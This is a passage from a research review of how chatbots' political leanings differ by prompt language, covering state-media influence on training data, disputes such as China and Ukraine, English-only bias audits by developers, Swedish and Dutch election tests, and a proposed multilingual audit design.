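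Newer evidence makes the role of English less certain. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* used the logit lens and found a strong English signal in Llama 2, a weaker one in Aya 23, and the weakest in Apertus, a more multilingual model. For Llama 3.1, one of the models that Weeber and colleagues retrained, the result depended heavily on the method. In the later layers, the logit lens still indicated English, while a method that compares internal states with typical states for each language already indicated the language of the task. The study could not determine which method was right, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly.

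A model does not need English to form representations shared across languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on text that was between 20 and 90 per cent English, and another on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese with no English. They broke the models' internal activity into features, which are components that respond to particular patterns in the text, and measured how evenly each feature responded across languages. In the 12-layer models, the middle layers responded to many languages, while the early and late layers were more language-specific. The model trained without English had the same structure.

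If the languages are linked in this way, training in any of them, not just English, might shift the answers in the others. Weeber and colleagues trained only in English, but this could be tested by repeating the experiment with French or German manifestos. If French training shifted English answers as much as English training shifts French ones, the influence would run equally in both directions, whereas if it changed mainly the French answers, English would have a special role.

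The features in these experiments mostly concerned simple material, such as the seasons or the opposite of a word, so they do not show that political opinions are shared across languages. Human values are closer to political opinions, and *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) found internal representations of seven of them in three model families across 16 languages. These representations differed between languages, depending partly on how much data each language had. The paper also found that researchers could influence a model's values in one language through another, which fits the earlier result that activation steering with English texts changed political answers in Turkish and French. Representations of values thus appear to be partly shared across languages.

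### Leaning before instruction tuning

The retraining results show that later training can shift a model's leaning in several languages together, but not where the original leaning came from. It could come from pretraining, the first stage of training, or from the instruction tuning that turns the resulting base model into a chatbot. Questionnaires are a poor way to find out because base models are hard to test with them. Weeber and colleagues left base models out because the models did not follow the answer format, and Labat and colleagues found none of the base models they tested consistent enough to keep.

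In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) put the same 239 statements, in English, to OLMo 3, whose developers have published versions from several stages of training. The base version leaned in the same direction as the tuned versions on each issue, but more weakly, and on two of the eight issues its stance was not statistically significant. The weaker scores could also be explained by the model misunderstanding the task, as with small models on the Compass.

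Tuning seems to have reinforced an existing leaning, at least in this model. Ceron and colleagues classified 1.77 times as many documents left-leaning as right-leaning in the main pretraining collection, and 6.28 times as many in the data for the first stage of tuning. But a smaller share of the tuning data than of the pretraining data was political.

The perplexity measure that Lerner and Yvon used needs no questionnaire, so it works equally well before and after tuning. They compared five base models with their tuned versions. In each of 10 languages, they ranked five party families by how predictable their manifestos were to the model, from 0 (least) to 4 (most), and averaged the ranks. A model that favoured no family would score 2.0 for each.

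| Party family | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | Gemma 3 4B, base | Gemma 3 4B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Social democratic | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Liberal | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Conservative | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Nationalist | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Tuning barely changed the order for Llama 3.1. For Gemma 3, conservative texts moved above social democratic ones, but nationalist texts stayed last. In every column, the liberal parties ranked below both the social democrats and the conservatives, so the ranking is not a simple scale from left to right.

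On speeches from the European Parliament, the correlation between base and tuned versions was at least 0.97 across eight political groups. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the unequal treatment of parties comes from pretraining and that tuning hardly affects it. This is convincing for predictability but less so for opinions, since both versions of a model may assign low probability to the same unusual wording, whatever answers they give to political questions.

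The objection that Weeber and colleagues raised about equal questionnaire scores also applies to the similar rankings across languages. A model could learn separately from German, Spanish and Swedish texts that nationalist manifestos are unusual, without using any shared representation of nationalism.

Combining the two methods would address both problems. Researchers could measure how predictable each party's manifestos are to the retrained versions of Llama 3.1 and check whether a large change in the model's answers also changes how the parties rank. If the ranking stayed the same, predictability would be a poor measure of leaning. If the ranking changed in German and Spanish after training only in English, that would be evidence that the model's political representations are shared across languages, and it would not rely on a translated questionnaire.

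## National disputes, state media and training data in a single language

Weeber and colleagues retrained and tested their models on issues such as welfare and law and order, which divide voters within each country. In disputes between countries, however, most of the text in a given language may favor the same side. If chatbots have separate leanings in different languages, the differences should be easiest to find in these disputes.

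The most detailed evidence concerns China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used six linked studies to trace how text that a government wrote or selected can affect a chatbot's answers.

### How state text enters the training data

The researchers began with Chinese text from 530,694 newspaper articles based on central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They looked for the same wording in the about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models.

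To detect copying, they compared runs of five consecutive words. If one document contains a runs, another contains b, and k runs appear in both, then, as long as no run repeats,

similarity = k ÷ √(a·b)

A similarity of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two documents of equal length reach that level when they share a fifth of their runs.

More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese collection, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3 and 24 per cent matched, depending on the name. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the copied text.

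Waight and colleagues point out that this is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio counts the first set of documents by copied wording but Wikipedia's by web address, so it leaves out Wikipedia text that appears on other sites. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to 12, which is still large.

Companies do not publish their commercial models' training data, so the researchers tested those models for memorised text. They took 20-word phrases typical of the state collections, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. The models did so for 3 to almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The state texts were therefore probably in their training data, although a model can memorise a phrase without its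 answers reflecting the view behind it.

### What happens when a model trains on more of it

To test the effect on answers, the researchers used a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, trained on very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or web pages that did not match the state collections. They then used the same English examples to train every version to answer questions, and gave each one 144 prompts about China. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a version without the extra Chinese text.

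After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Part of the effect therefore came from training on more Chinese text of any kind, and the scripted articles added to it. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, but after retraining on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democracy.

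The shift was strongest in Chinese. Waight and colleagues had trained the model in simplified Chinese, and the shift spread most to traditional Chinese and Japanese and less to Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. Weeber and colleagues, by contrast, trained in English alone and found no clear differences between English and four other European languages. All five languages use the Latin alphabet and share many word fragments, which may help a political shift spread. The training methods also differed, since Weeber and colleagues rewarded particular answers, while Waight and colleagues only trained the model on more text.

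The experiment shows that training on state articles can make a model's answers more favourable, but the effect could be much smaller in a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on these articles last, and models tend to be influenced more by text from late in their training. A commercial model's training data mixes such articles with everything else.

### The same question in Chinese and English

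The researchers then compared answers from commercial models. They asked GPT-3.5 about political leaders, institutions and systems in both languages and translated the answers into the same language. Nine assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which prompt had produced it. On 70 prompts about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 per cent of the time. On 191 prompts about other countries and subjects, they did so 52.8 per cent of the time, close to chance, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

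The researchers then used language models as judges, which allowed them to compare more chatbots.

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China, % |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus | 88.2 |

The larger model from each company had the larger difference. The pattern also appeared with 822 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that users had asked ChatGPT, and 130 that users had posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. These models are now old, but the researchers report that they replicated the comparison with the newest models available at publication.

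The percentages measure how often one answer is more favourable, not by how much. A model that was always very slightly more favourable to China in Chinese would score 100 per cent, even if it took the same position in both languages. The balances of favourable and unfavourable texts in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* better show the size of the change.

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that all 11 models tested were more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English, wherever their developers were based. The study paired its questions so that any tendency to answer yes would cancel out. It included no experiments on training data, so it is stronger evidence that answers differ by language than that training data causes the difference.

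The developer's country matters too. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave more favourable answers than GPT-4o to 99 per cent of the prompts, in both English and Chinese. But Chinese models differ. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, and it answered "Yes" and listed the bodies that had documented violations.

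### Media freedom in 37 countries

If state media cause the difference, similar differences should appear in other countries where the government controls the press. Waight and colleagues selected 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language. They put about 134 prompts per country to four models, in the national language and in English, and had a language model judge which answer was more favourable to the country. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

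For countries with little media freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than answers in English. For countries with a free press, the answers differed little between the two languages, or the English ones were more favourable. The pattern held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. It did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same 37 languages, so it depended on the country in the question.

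The comparison of 37 countries shows a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. Their governments may remove criticism from the web, and their citizens may avoid writing it, so models could give more favourable answers even if they had never been trained on state newspapers. Waight and colleagues regard censorship as part of the same influence. Their explanation is plausible given the training experiment, but the comparison alone could not establish it.

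Favouring a government is also different from leaning left or right. Vietnam, which has a communist government, and Türkiye, which has a conservative one, are among the 37 countries. If answers in each language moved towards the local government's views, they would shift left in Vietnamese and right in Turkish. An average over many languages could then show no shift, even though the answers had changed in both Vietnamese and Turkish.

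### The war in Ukraine

Smirnov gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same English version of a May 2019 open letter in two conversations, one with prompts in Russian and the other with prompts in Ukrainian. In the letter, Ukrainian civil society groups set out "red lines" for the new president, Volodymyr Zelensky. In each conversation, Smirnov asked for a translation, then a political analysis, and then a description of the signatories.

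The two analyses agreed on the facts, including the date, the types of organisation involved and Zelensky's 73 per cent of the vote. The Russian analysis resembled Russian state media's portrayal of Ukrainian activists. It described the signatories as a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision" and concluded that the letter did not defend democracy. The Ukrainian analysis, which resembled Western political science, described them as a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" and their letter as a normal way for citizens to restrain a government.

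This vivid example is weak evidence of a general pattern because Smirnov ran only one conversation in each language. Two conversations in Russian might have differed from each other just as much. The three requests in each conversation were also not independent, because a loaded phrase in an early reply can influence later ones. Running each conversation 20 times would show how often the contrast appears.

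*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, cited earlier for the correlation with public opinion of Russia, measured how far GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements, repeating each question ten times in each of 112 languages. The balance is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, and ranges from -100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian).

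| Prompt language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | -70.49 |
| Swedish | -53.87 |
| Russian | -44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | -42.72 |
| Sango | -27.31 |

The models favoured Ukraine in every language, but much more strongly in some than in others. The results for the politicians' names in six languages showed the same pattern.

As on the Political Compass, poor comprehension could explain some of the variation, because guessing pulls scores towards zero. A model that would score -55 with full understanding but guesses half the time will score -27.5, close to the figure for Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little text online. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, this shift towards zero would look like a move towards Russia. But there is plenty of text in Russian and Mandarin, so poor comprehension is unlikely to explain the gap between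 those languages and Swedish.

### Disputes between neighbours

Alali and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o-mini changed sides on the Aegean islands, also compared language with other ways of altering a prompt. They asked nine models directly about 24 issues. Then they added an argument for the opposite side, added arguments for both sides, reversed the question (so that "justified" became "unjustified"), or translated it into the languages of the countries involved. Two models could not answer the translated questions. These are the changes of stance in the other seven:

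| Change to the prompt | Changes of stance |
|---|---|
| Translation | 30 |
| Opposing argument | 27 |
| Arguments for both sides | 25 |
| Reversed question | 15 |

The researchers conclude that translation had the strongest effect, but the counts are not quite comparable. They translated only 18 of the 24 issues, so the 30 changes after translation were out of 126 stances (24 per cent), while the 27 changes after a one-sentence opposing argument were out of 168 (16 per cent). However, they translated seven of the issues into two languages and counted a change in either, which gave translation two chances to change those stances. Language clearly had a strong effect, but it may have been only slightly stronger than the effect of the argument.

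On those seven issues, the models took opposite sides in the two languages in 18 of 49 cases (36.7 per cent). Some of these reversals may be chance. On Kashmir, for example, eight of the nine models gave conflicting answers in English when the researchers rephrased the question. On the war in Ukraine, by contrast, none of the seven models changed its answer about which side was justified between Russian and Ukrainian prompts. That fits the finding from 112 languages and suggests that Smirnov's contrast was in tone and interpretation rather than in which side a model supported.

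### Why one study found almost no difference

Unlike most of this work, *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* found only marginal differences between languages. Its researchers collected 109 historical events, each involving two of four countries: the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, four models read a neutral description and a statement of each country's view. The models could choose either view, call both correct or call both wrong.

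The study's tables show some larger changes. For the 14 events between the United States and China, the percentages correspond to these numbers of events:

| Model | US view, English | US view, Chinese | China's view, English | China's view, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| GigaChat-Max | 10 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

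GPT-4o-mini chose China's view twice as often when asked in Chinese. But Qwen and Llama also chose the American view more often in Chinese, because they labeled both views correct or both wrong less often. With only 14 events, one changed answer moves a model's score by seven percentage points.

The study's conclusion seems better supported when all 62 events involving China are combined. The four models chose China's view 80 times out of 248 (32 per cent) in English and 87 times (35 per cent) in Chinese. Telling them in English to answer as a Chinese patriot had a much larger effect. Each model then chose China's view on at least 13 of the 14 events involving both China and the United States.

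The contrast with Waight and colleagues most likely comes from the difference in tasks. A model describing China's political system from memory depends on its training text, and much of the Chinese text may come from the state. In the study of historical events, the prompt already contained both sides' arguments, so the model had less need to draw on its training text. Asking a model to choose between fixed positions is also a less sensitive test than judging which of two answers is more favorable. GPT-4o-mini could choose the American view in both languages and still describe China more favorably in Chinese, and only the second test would detect that difference.

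Researchers could test both explanations by asking the models to judge the same events with and without the two statements. If the difference between languages grew without the statements, it would probably come from what the models had learned in each language.

### Company rules and web searches

Differences between languages may also have causes other than training text. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) compared answers about Russian, Ukrainian and American politics from ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard. Bard consistently refused to answer Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin, even where Google Search offered the information. Its refusals generally matched censorship guidelines that, according to leaks connected to the Russian company Yandex, came from the Russian authorities.

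The case is old but still informative. A model that had only absorbed Russian state media would probably praise Putin in Russian, so refusing to answer looks more like the result of a restriction that Google added to the product. As with the Swiss referendums, a comparison that leaves out refusals would miss this difference. Urman and Makhortykh also found that the chatbots made false claims more often in Russian and Ukrainian than in English, which is a difference in accuracy but not necessarily in political stance.

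Chatbots that search the web can also find different sources in different languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million articles from state media in 114 languages and found that these outlets supply up to 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. When models used state media aimed at foreign audiences, their answers differed more between languages. ISD, which studies extremism and disinformation, put 300 queries to chatbots in five languages, and 18 per cent of the responses included content attributed to the Russian state. The figure was just over 10 per cent for neutral questions and almost a quarter for questions designed to elicit pro-Russian views. The wording of a question can therefore affect which sources a chatbot finds, and translation can change the wording.

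Researchers could remove this influence by testing a model with search switched off. They could then compare the results with those from the full product, which most people use.

### What a model trained in one language would show

A model trained only on Spanish could not have picked up its politics from English text. Comparing it with a multilingual model would therefore help to show how much each language contributes. Suppose that researchers trained three models of the same size, one on Spanish, one on English and one on both, and gave them all the same political test. Let S and E be the scores of the two monolingual models, and let s and e be the scores of the multilingual model in Spanish and English. The share of the difference that survives joint training is

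share kept = (e − s) ÷ (E − S)

If the Spanish model scored -2, the English one -5, and the multilingual one -3 in Spanish and -4 in English, the share would be one third. A share near 1 would support a separate leaning in each language, and a share near 0 would support a single leaning across both. The calculation only works if the monolingual models clearly differ and the test measures the same thing in both languages. The researchers would also have to finetune all three models the same way, since finetuning on English examples could introduce English politics into the Spanish model.

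There is little evidence on the political leanings of models trained in a single language. Most of it comes from multilingual models later adapted to one language, which retain what they learned from the others. The bilingual models that Weeber and colleagues tested gave answers too unstable to interpret. Adapting a model to a language also does not reliably make its answers match the views of that language's speakers, as the model finetuned for Ukrainian showed.

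In their study of Pakistani languages, Nadeem and colleagues finetuned four models for Urdu, including GPT-3.5 and a version of Google's Gemma, and measured how far each was from the centre of the Political Compass. If x is the economic score and y the social one, then

bias score = √(x² + y²)

This score ignores direction, so a model that moved from -3 to 3 on the economic axis, crossing from left to right, would keep the same score. A heading in the study also calls culturally adapted models less biased, which conflicts with a sentence that describes the Urdu models as retaining or amplifying bias. Two of the four models, BERT and RoBERTa, were designed to fill in missing words, not to write answers, so they are a poor guide to chatbots.

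The experiment with Llama 2 comes closer. The model had seen very little Chinese before, so almost all the Chinese text it learned from came from a source the researchers controlled. Its answers became more favourable to the government even when that text was a random sample of web pages. A model trained only on Chinese might shift further in the same direction, but this experiment can't test that, because Llama 2 had already learned a lot from English text and nobody can remove the effect of that training afterwards.

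Products made for speakers of one language offer another, less controlled comparison. According to the European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Yandex's chatbot Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86 per cent of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86 per cent of the same questions in English. Euronews (2026) reports that the test had seven questions, so 86 per cent probably means six. Alice's Russian answers could come from Russian training text, rules that Yandex set, or both. GigaChat, another Russian-made model, preferred the American view to the Soviet one on 16 of 25 events when asked in English, so a Russian developer does not always produce a pro-Russian model.

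### A language is not a country

Waight and colleagues restricted their last study to countries where most of a language's speakers live, because only there can one government shape much of a model's training data in that language. None of the 37 countries was tested in English, Spanish, Arabic, French or German. The finding about media freedom therefore does not apply directly to most of the languages in which researchers have measured chatbots' left-right leaning.

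A model learns Spanish from newspapers in Madrid, Mexico City and Buenos Aires, and from Cuban state media. English text comes from the United States, India, Nigeria and many other countries, and from people who use it as a second language. Even in Russian, no single government controls all the text, because Ukrainians and Russian exiles publish in it too. This may be one reason the models were slightly less pro-Ukrainian in Mandarin than in Russian.

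Four Arab states imposed a blockade on Qatar in 2017. Both sides speak Arabic, so Alali and colleagues could not assign each side a different language. Every model they tested called the blockade unjustified, and no change to the prompt altered that answer. The shared language may partly explain this, but it cannot be the whole reason, since even arguments for the blockade did not change the answer.

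Converting scores for languages into scores for countries can produce misleading results. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* gives each country the average score of its official languages. Every country whose only official language is Spanish therefore gets the same score, whatever its people or government think of Russia. The Central African Republic, whose official languages are Sango and French, ranks as the most Russia-leaning country at -38.25. If that is the average of Sango (-27.31) and French, the score for French must be about -49, slightly more pro-Ukrainian than the average country (-47.92). The country's top ranking would then depend entirely on Sango, the language the models may have understood least.

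The correlations became stronger when the study combined countries with the same languages, rising from 0.569 to 0.644 for favourable opinion of Russia and from 0.384 to 0.448 for United Nations votes. This would be expected if language reflects something about large regions but not the differences between countries that share a language.

Speakers of different languages within one country can also differ politically. GPT-3.5 opposed Catalan independence about twice as often in Spanish as in Catalan, although most Catalan speakers live in Spain and can read both languages. In Switzerland, by contrast, the differences between models' votes when asked in French and in German did not match the divide between French-speaking and German-speaking cantons. Swiss voters are a small share of the people who write in either language, so a model asked in French may draw mostly on text from France.

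## What an audit conducted only in English can show

Chatbot companies offer the same product in dozens of languages, but the political tests that OpenAI and Anthropic publish concentrate on the United States.

### What developers and governments check

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The company took the topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. A model graded each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

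OpenAI describes its audit as "a detailed evaluation of U.S. English interactions". It says the main kinds of bias looked the same across regions in early results, and infers that the method works globally, but it gives no figures. The same kind of bias could still favor different sides in different languages. For example, a chatbot's main fault in both English and Turkish could be one-sided coverage that favors the left in one language and the right in the other.

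The evaluation also leaves out web search, which can add its own language differences. Karlstad University's *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News* describes a test of Microsoft's Copilot on Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, with prompts in English, German, Swedish and two forms of written Chinese. The researchers found that Copilot relied too heavily on English-language sources.

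Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might ask for help on healthcare, once from a Democratic perspective and once from a Republican one. A grader checks whether the model gave both requests the same depth and quality of help. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent, against 97 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic writes that it "primarily focused on current US political discourse" and did not assess other countries' politics.

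Anthropic was still using the same 1,350 pairs a year later. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos a score of 98.3 per cent on the political test but does not name the language used. The card's child safety results cover "all tested languages", so Anthropic already runs some safety tests in several languages and could presumably do the same for politics.

The United States government has also put pressure on AI companies. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic publicised its evaluation while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The order gives companies a reason to look balanced to American officials, but probably little reason to test their models in Swedish or Catalan.

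### Sweden: eight parties and 148,302 texts

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models in Swedish a few weeks before that year's parliamentary election. They took 97 propositions from three popular Swedish voting advice applications and added ten of their own. The propositions included whether owners of independent schools may take profits and whether the state should keep its monopoly on alcohol sales. They combined each one with 77 writing tasks, from policy briefs to Instagram captions, and three framings (neutral, for and against):

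107 × 77 × 3 × 6 = 148,302 texts

Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the texts, and the researchers averaged the grades for the neutral framing into a position b between -2 (against) and 2 (for). Each party's position p on a proposition was -2, -1, 1 or 2. The distance between a model and a party is the average of |b − p| over the 97 propositions. These are the distances for three of the models, with the parties ordered from left to right:

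| Party | Claude | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Greens | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, though Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

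As on the Wahl-O-Mat, neutral answers make the comparison with parties less clear. A text that takes no side scores 0, which puts it between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to whichever party chose "completely agree" or "completely disagree" least often. GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 propositions, and every distance in the study is between 1.45 and 1.92. GPT's closeness to the Social Democrats and the Centre Party may therefore largely reflect those parties' milder answers.

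The individual propositions are more informative. Grok scored 1.22 on requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged -0.03. It scored -0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the others averaged 0.83. Chalmers University of Technology announced that only Grok stood out, which is correct for the direction of its texts. But GPT was the furthest from the other models on average (0.43, compared with 0.35 for Grok), because its texts so often took no side.

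An English test on American topics could not have produced these findings, because it would not include the Swedish propositions or parties. Bruinsma and colleagues note that every model in a similar American study was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. In Sweden, the same kind of test put most models near a large party slightly left of centre, with no clear preference. Translating the Swedish propositions into English would have covered the right issues, but it would have tested the models' English output, and Swedish voters mostly read the Swedish output.

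However, the Swedish study had no English prompts, so it can't show that the language made any difference. The parties, issues and language all differed between the two countries. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the *Washington Post* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of cases. Comparing this with ChatGPT's neutral result in Swedish could mislead, because the two tests used different methods, which could account for the whole difference.

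The Swedish results have two further limits. Human coders had not yet finished coding the 540 texts prepared to check the grader. The researchers also sent each prompt only once, so they can't tell whether a model's answer on a single task reflects a settled stance or chance, although averaging over 77 tasks reduces the problem.

### The Netherlands: two parties get most of the advice

The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots as voting advisers before the October 2025 election. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the authority gave 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. It compared their advice with the results of two established voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas.

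The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' own announcement, *AP warns* (2025), states that chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 per cent of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80 per cent. Parliament had 15 parties at the time, so if each had the same number of profiles, an accurate adviser would have put these two first about 13 per cent of the time. The chatbots almost never recommended the Christian Democratic CDA or the farmers' party BBB, even to profiles that matched those parties exactly.

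A left-right score could have missed this completely, because a chatbot that sends every voter on the left to one party and every voter on the right to another gives advice that averages out near the centre and looks balanced. Only a test that counts recommendations for each party can reveal the fault. A test built around Democrats and Republicans includes no small centrist parties, so it can't show whether a chatbot overlooks them.

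Neither account states which language the prompts were in, so the test is good evidence of how chatbots handle Dutch politics, but not of how using Dutch affects their answers. The authority asked companies to prevent people from using their chatbots for voting advice, and argued that systems which give such advice should meet the European Union's rules for high-risk AI, including those on accuracy and consistency. These demands are more about correct advice than political neutrality.

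### What carries over from English

An English audit directly supports claims only about English answers to the kind of task it used. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, while the *Washington Post* found that Grok's answers leaned left more often than not. The versions of Grok may differ, but both results could also be true of one model, because a chatbot can help both sides equally well when asked to argue for them and still favour one when the prompt doesn't specify a side.

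Beyond English, the support depends on the claim:

| Claim | Support from an English audit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model is on the left in German or Spanish | Fair, if its English score is far from the centre | Most models stayed on the same side in well-resourced European languages |
| Model A is further left than model B | Weak | Four or five of ten pairs changed order in the test by Levy Yeyati and colleagues |
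| The model takes a given stance on one issue | Weak | Totals can match while individual answers differ |
| The model rarely refuses | Very weak | Refusal rates varied widely even among Switzerland's languages |
| The model is even-handed about a national dispute | Very weak | Some models changed sides with the language |

An audit in English, or in any other single language, also can't show which models are consistent across languages. GPT-5.4's votes on the Swiss referendums were almost identical in four languages, but Mistral Large's were not.

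Telling a model in English to answer as, for example, a Brazilian voter is a poor substitute for asking it in Portuguese, though some researchers have tried to study other electorates this way. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, changing the prompt language in the study by Helwe and colleagues spread a model's positions about two and a half times as widely as changing its assigned nationality did, though translation may account for some of the spread.

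### A design for a multilingual audit

The faults found in earlier studies suggest the following procedure.

1. Choose languages that many people use with the chatbot, and add at least one that is distant from English and one smaller language whose speakers share a country with a larger one, such as Catalan.
2. Take statements from the politics of each place, and put every statement to the model in every language. If Swedish statements appear only in Swedish, nobody can separate the effect of the language from the effect of the topic.
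3. Use native or official wording where it exists, and commission a second translation from someone who has not seen the first. A gap that appears with only one version probably comes from the translation.
4. Write a paraphrase and an opposite for each statement. The opposite helps to cancel a habit of agreeing.
5. Ask each question several times, in a new conversation each time, with memory and web search switched off and the user's location held constant. Test the product with search switched on separately.
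6. Count refusals, unreadable answers and blank answers separately in each language, and give the lowest and highest scores that the missing answers allow.
7. Have people check the grader on both left-wing and right-wing texts in every language.
8. Publish each language's results on their own before calculating any average, which can hide opposite shifts.

Step 5 requires a way to tell a language effect from chance, and a recent audit of ChatGPT's memory shows one. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 American users asked their own accounts the same election questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies rated the partisan slant of each answer without knowing which setting had produced it. The researchers then compared two differences in slant: the difference between an answer with memory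 and one without, and the difference between two answers without memory, which could only be due to chance.

An auditor could do the same with languages. Let a and a′ be two answers in the same language to the same statement, each converted to a score, and let b be an answer in another language. Then

excess = average |a − b| − average |a − a′|

where the second average covers both languages. An excess near zero means that switching language changes the answers no more than asking again does. In the preliminary results on memory, the excess was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on a seven-point scale.

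The excess has no direction, so it measures changes in stance but not in leaning. The researchers therefore also calculated the average shift towards the user's own party, which was 0.10 standard deviations. The equivalent in a language audit would be the average shift to the left or right.

Blank answers should be counted separately in step 6 because they can have a purely technical cause. In the Swedish study, DeepSeek returned 1,720 blank texts, about 7 per cent of its total, and all but one had hit a length limit. It refused only 2.9 per cent of the time. The limit was in tokens, and some languages need more tokens than others for the same text, so a single limit could cut off more answers in Catalan or Persian than in English.

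Two graders that usually agree can still apply different rules, which is why step 7 involves people. In Anthropic's evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one was neutral and apparently helpful but did not do what the user asked. This mattered most for Llama 4, the lowest-scoring model. If a model sidesteps requests more often in one language than another, the choice of grader could create or hide a difference between the languages.

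### Counting the calls

Suppose an auditor tests five models in English, German, Spanish and Catalan, with 15 statements from the political debates in each language, or 60 in total. Each statement has one original version and two independent translations into each of the other three languages:

1 + (3 × 2) = 7 versions

Each version comes in three forms (the statement, a paraphrase and an opposite), and the auditor asks everything five times:

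60 × 7 × 3 × 5 = 6,300 calls per model

With five models, the four-language audit would take 31,500 calls, about eight times as many as Levy Yeyati and colleagues planned and about a fifth of the number in the Swedish study. The same audit with 60 statements in English alone would take 60 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 4,500 calls, one-seventh as many. At an assumed price of one cent per call, the four-language audit would cost $315.

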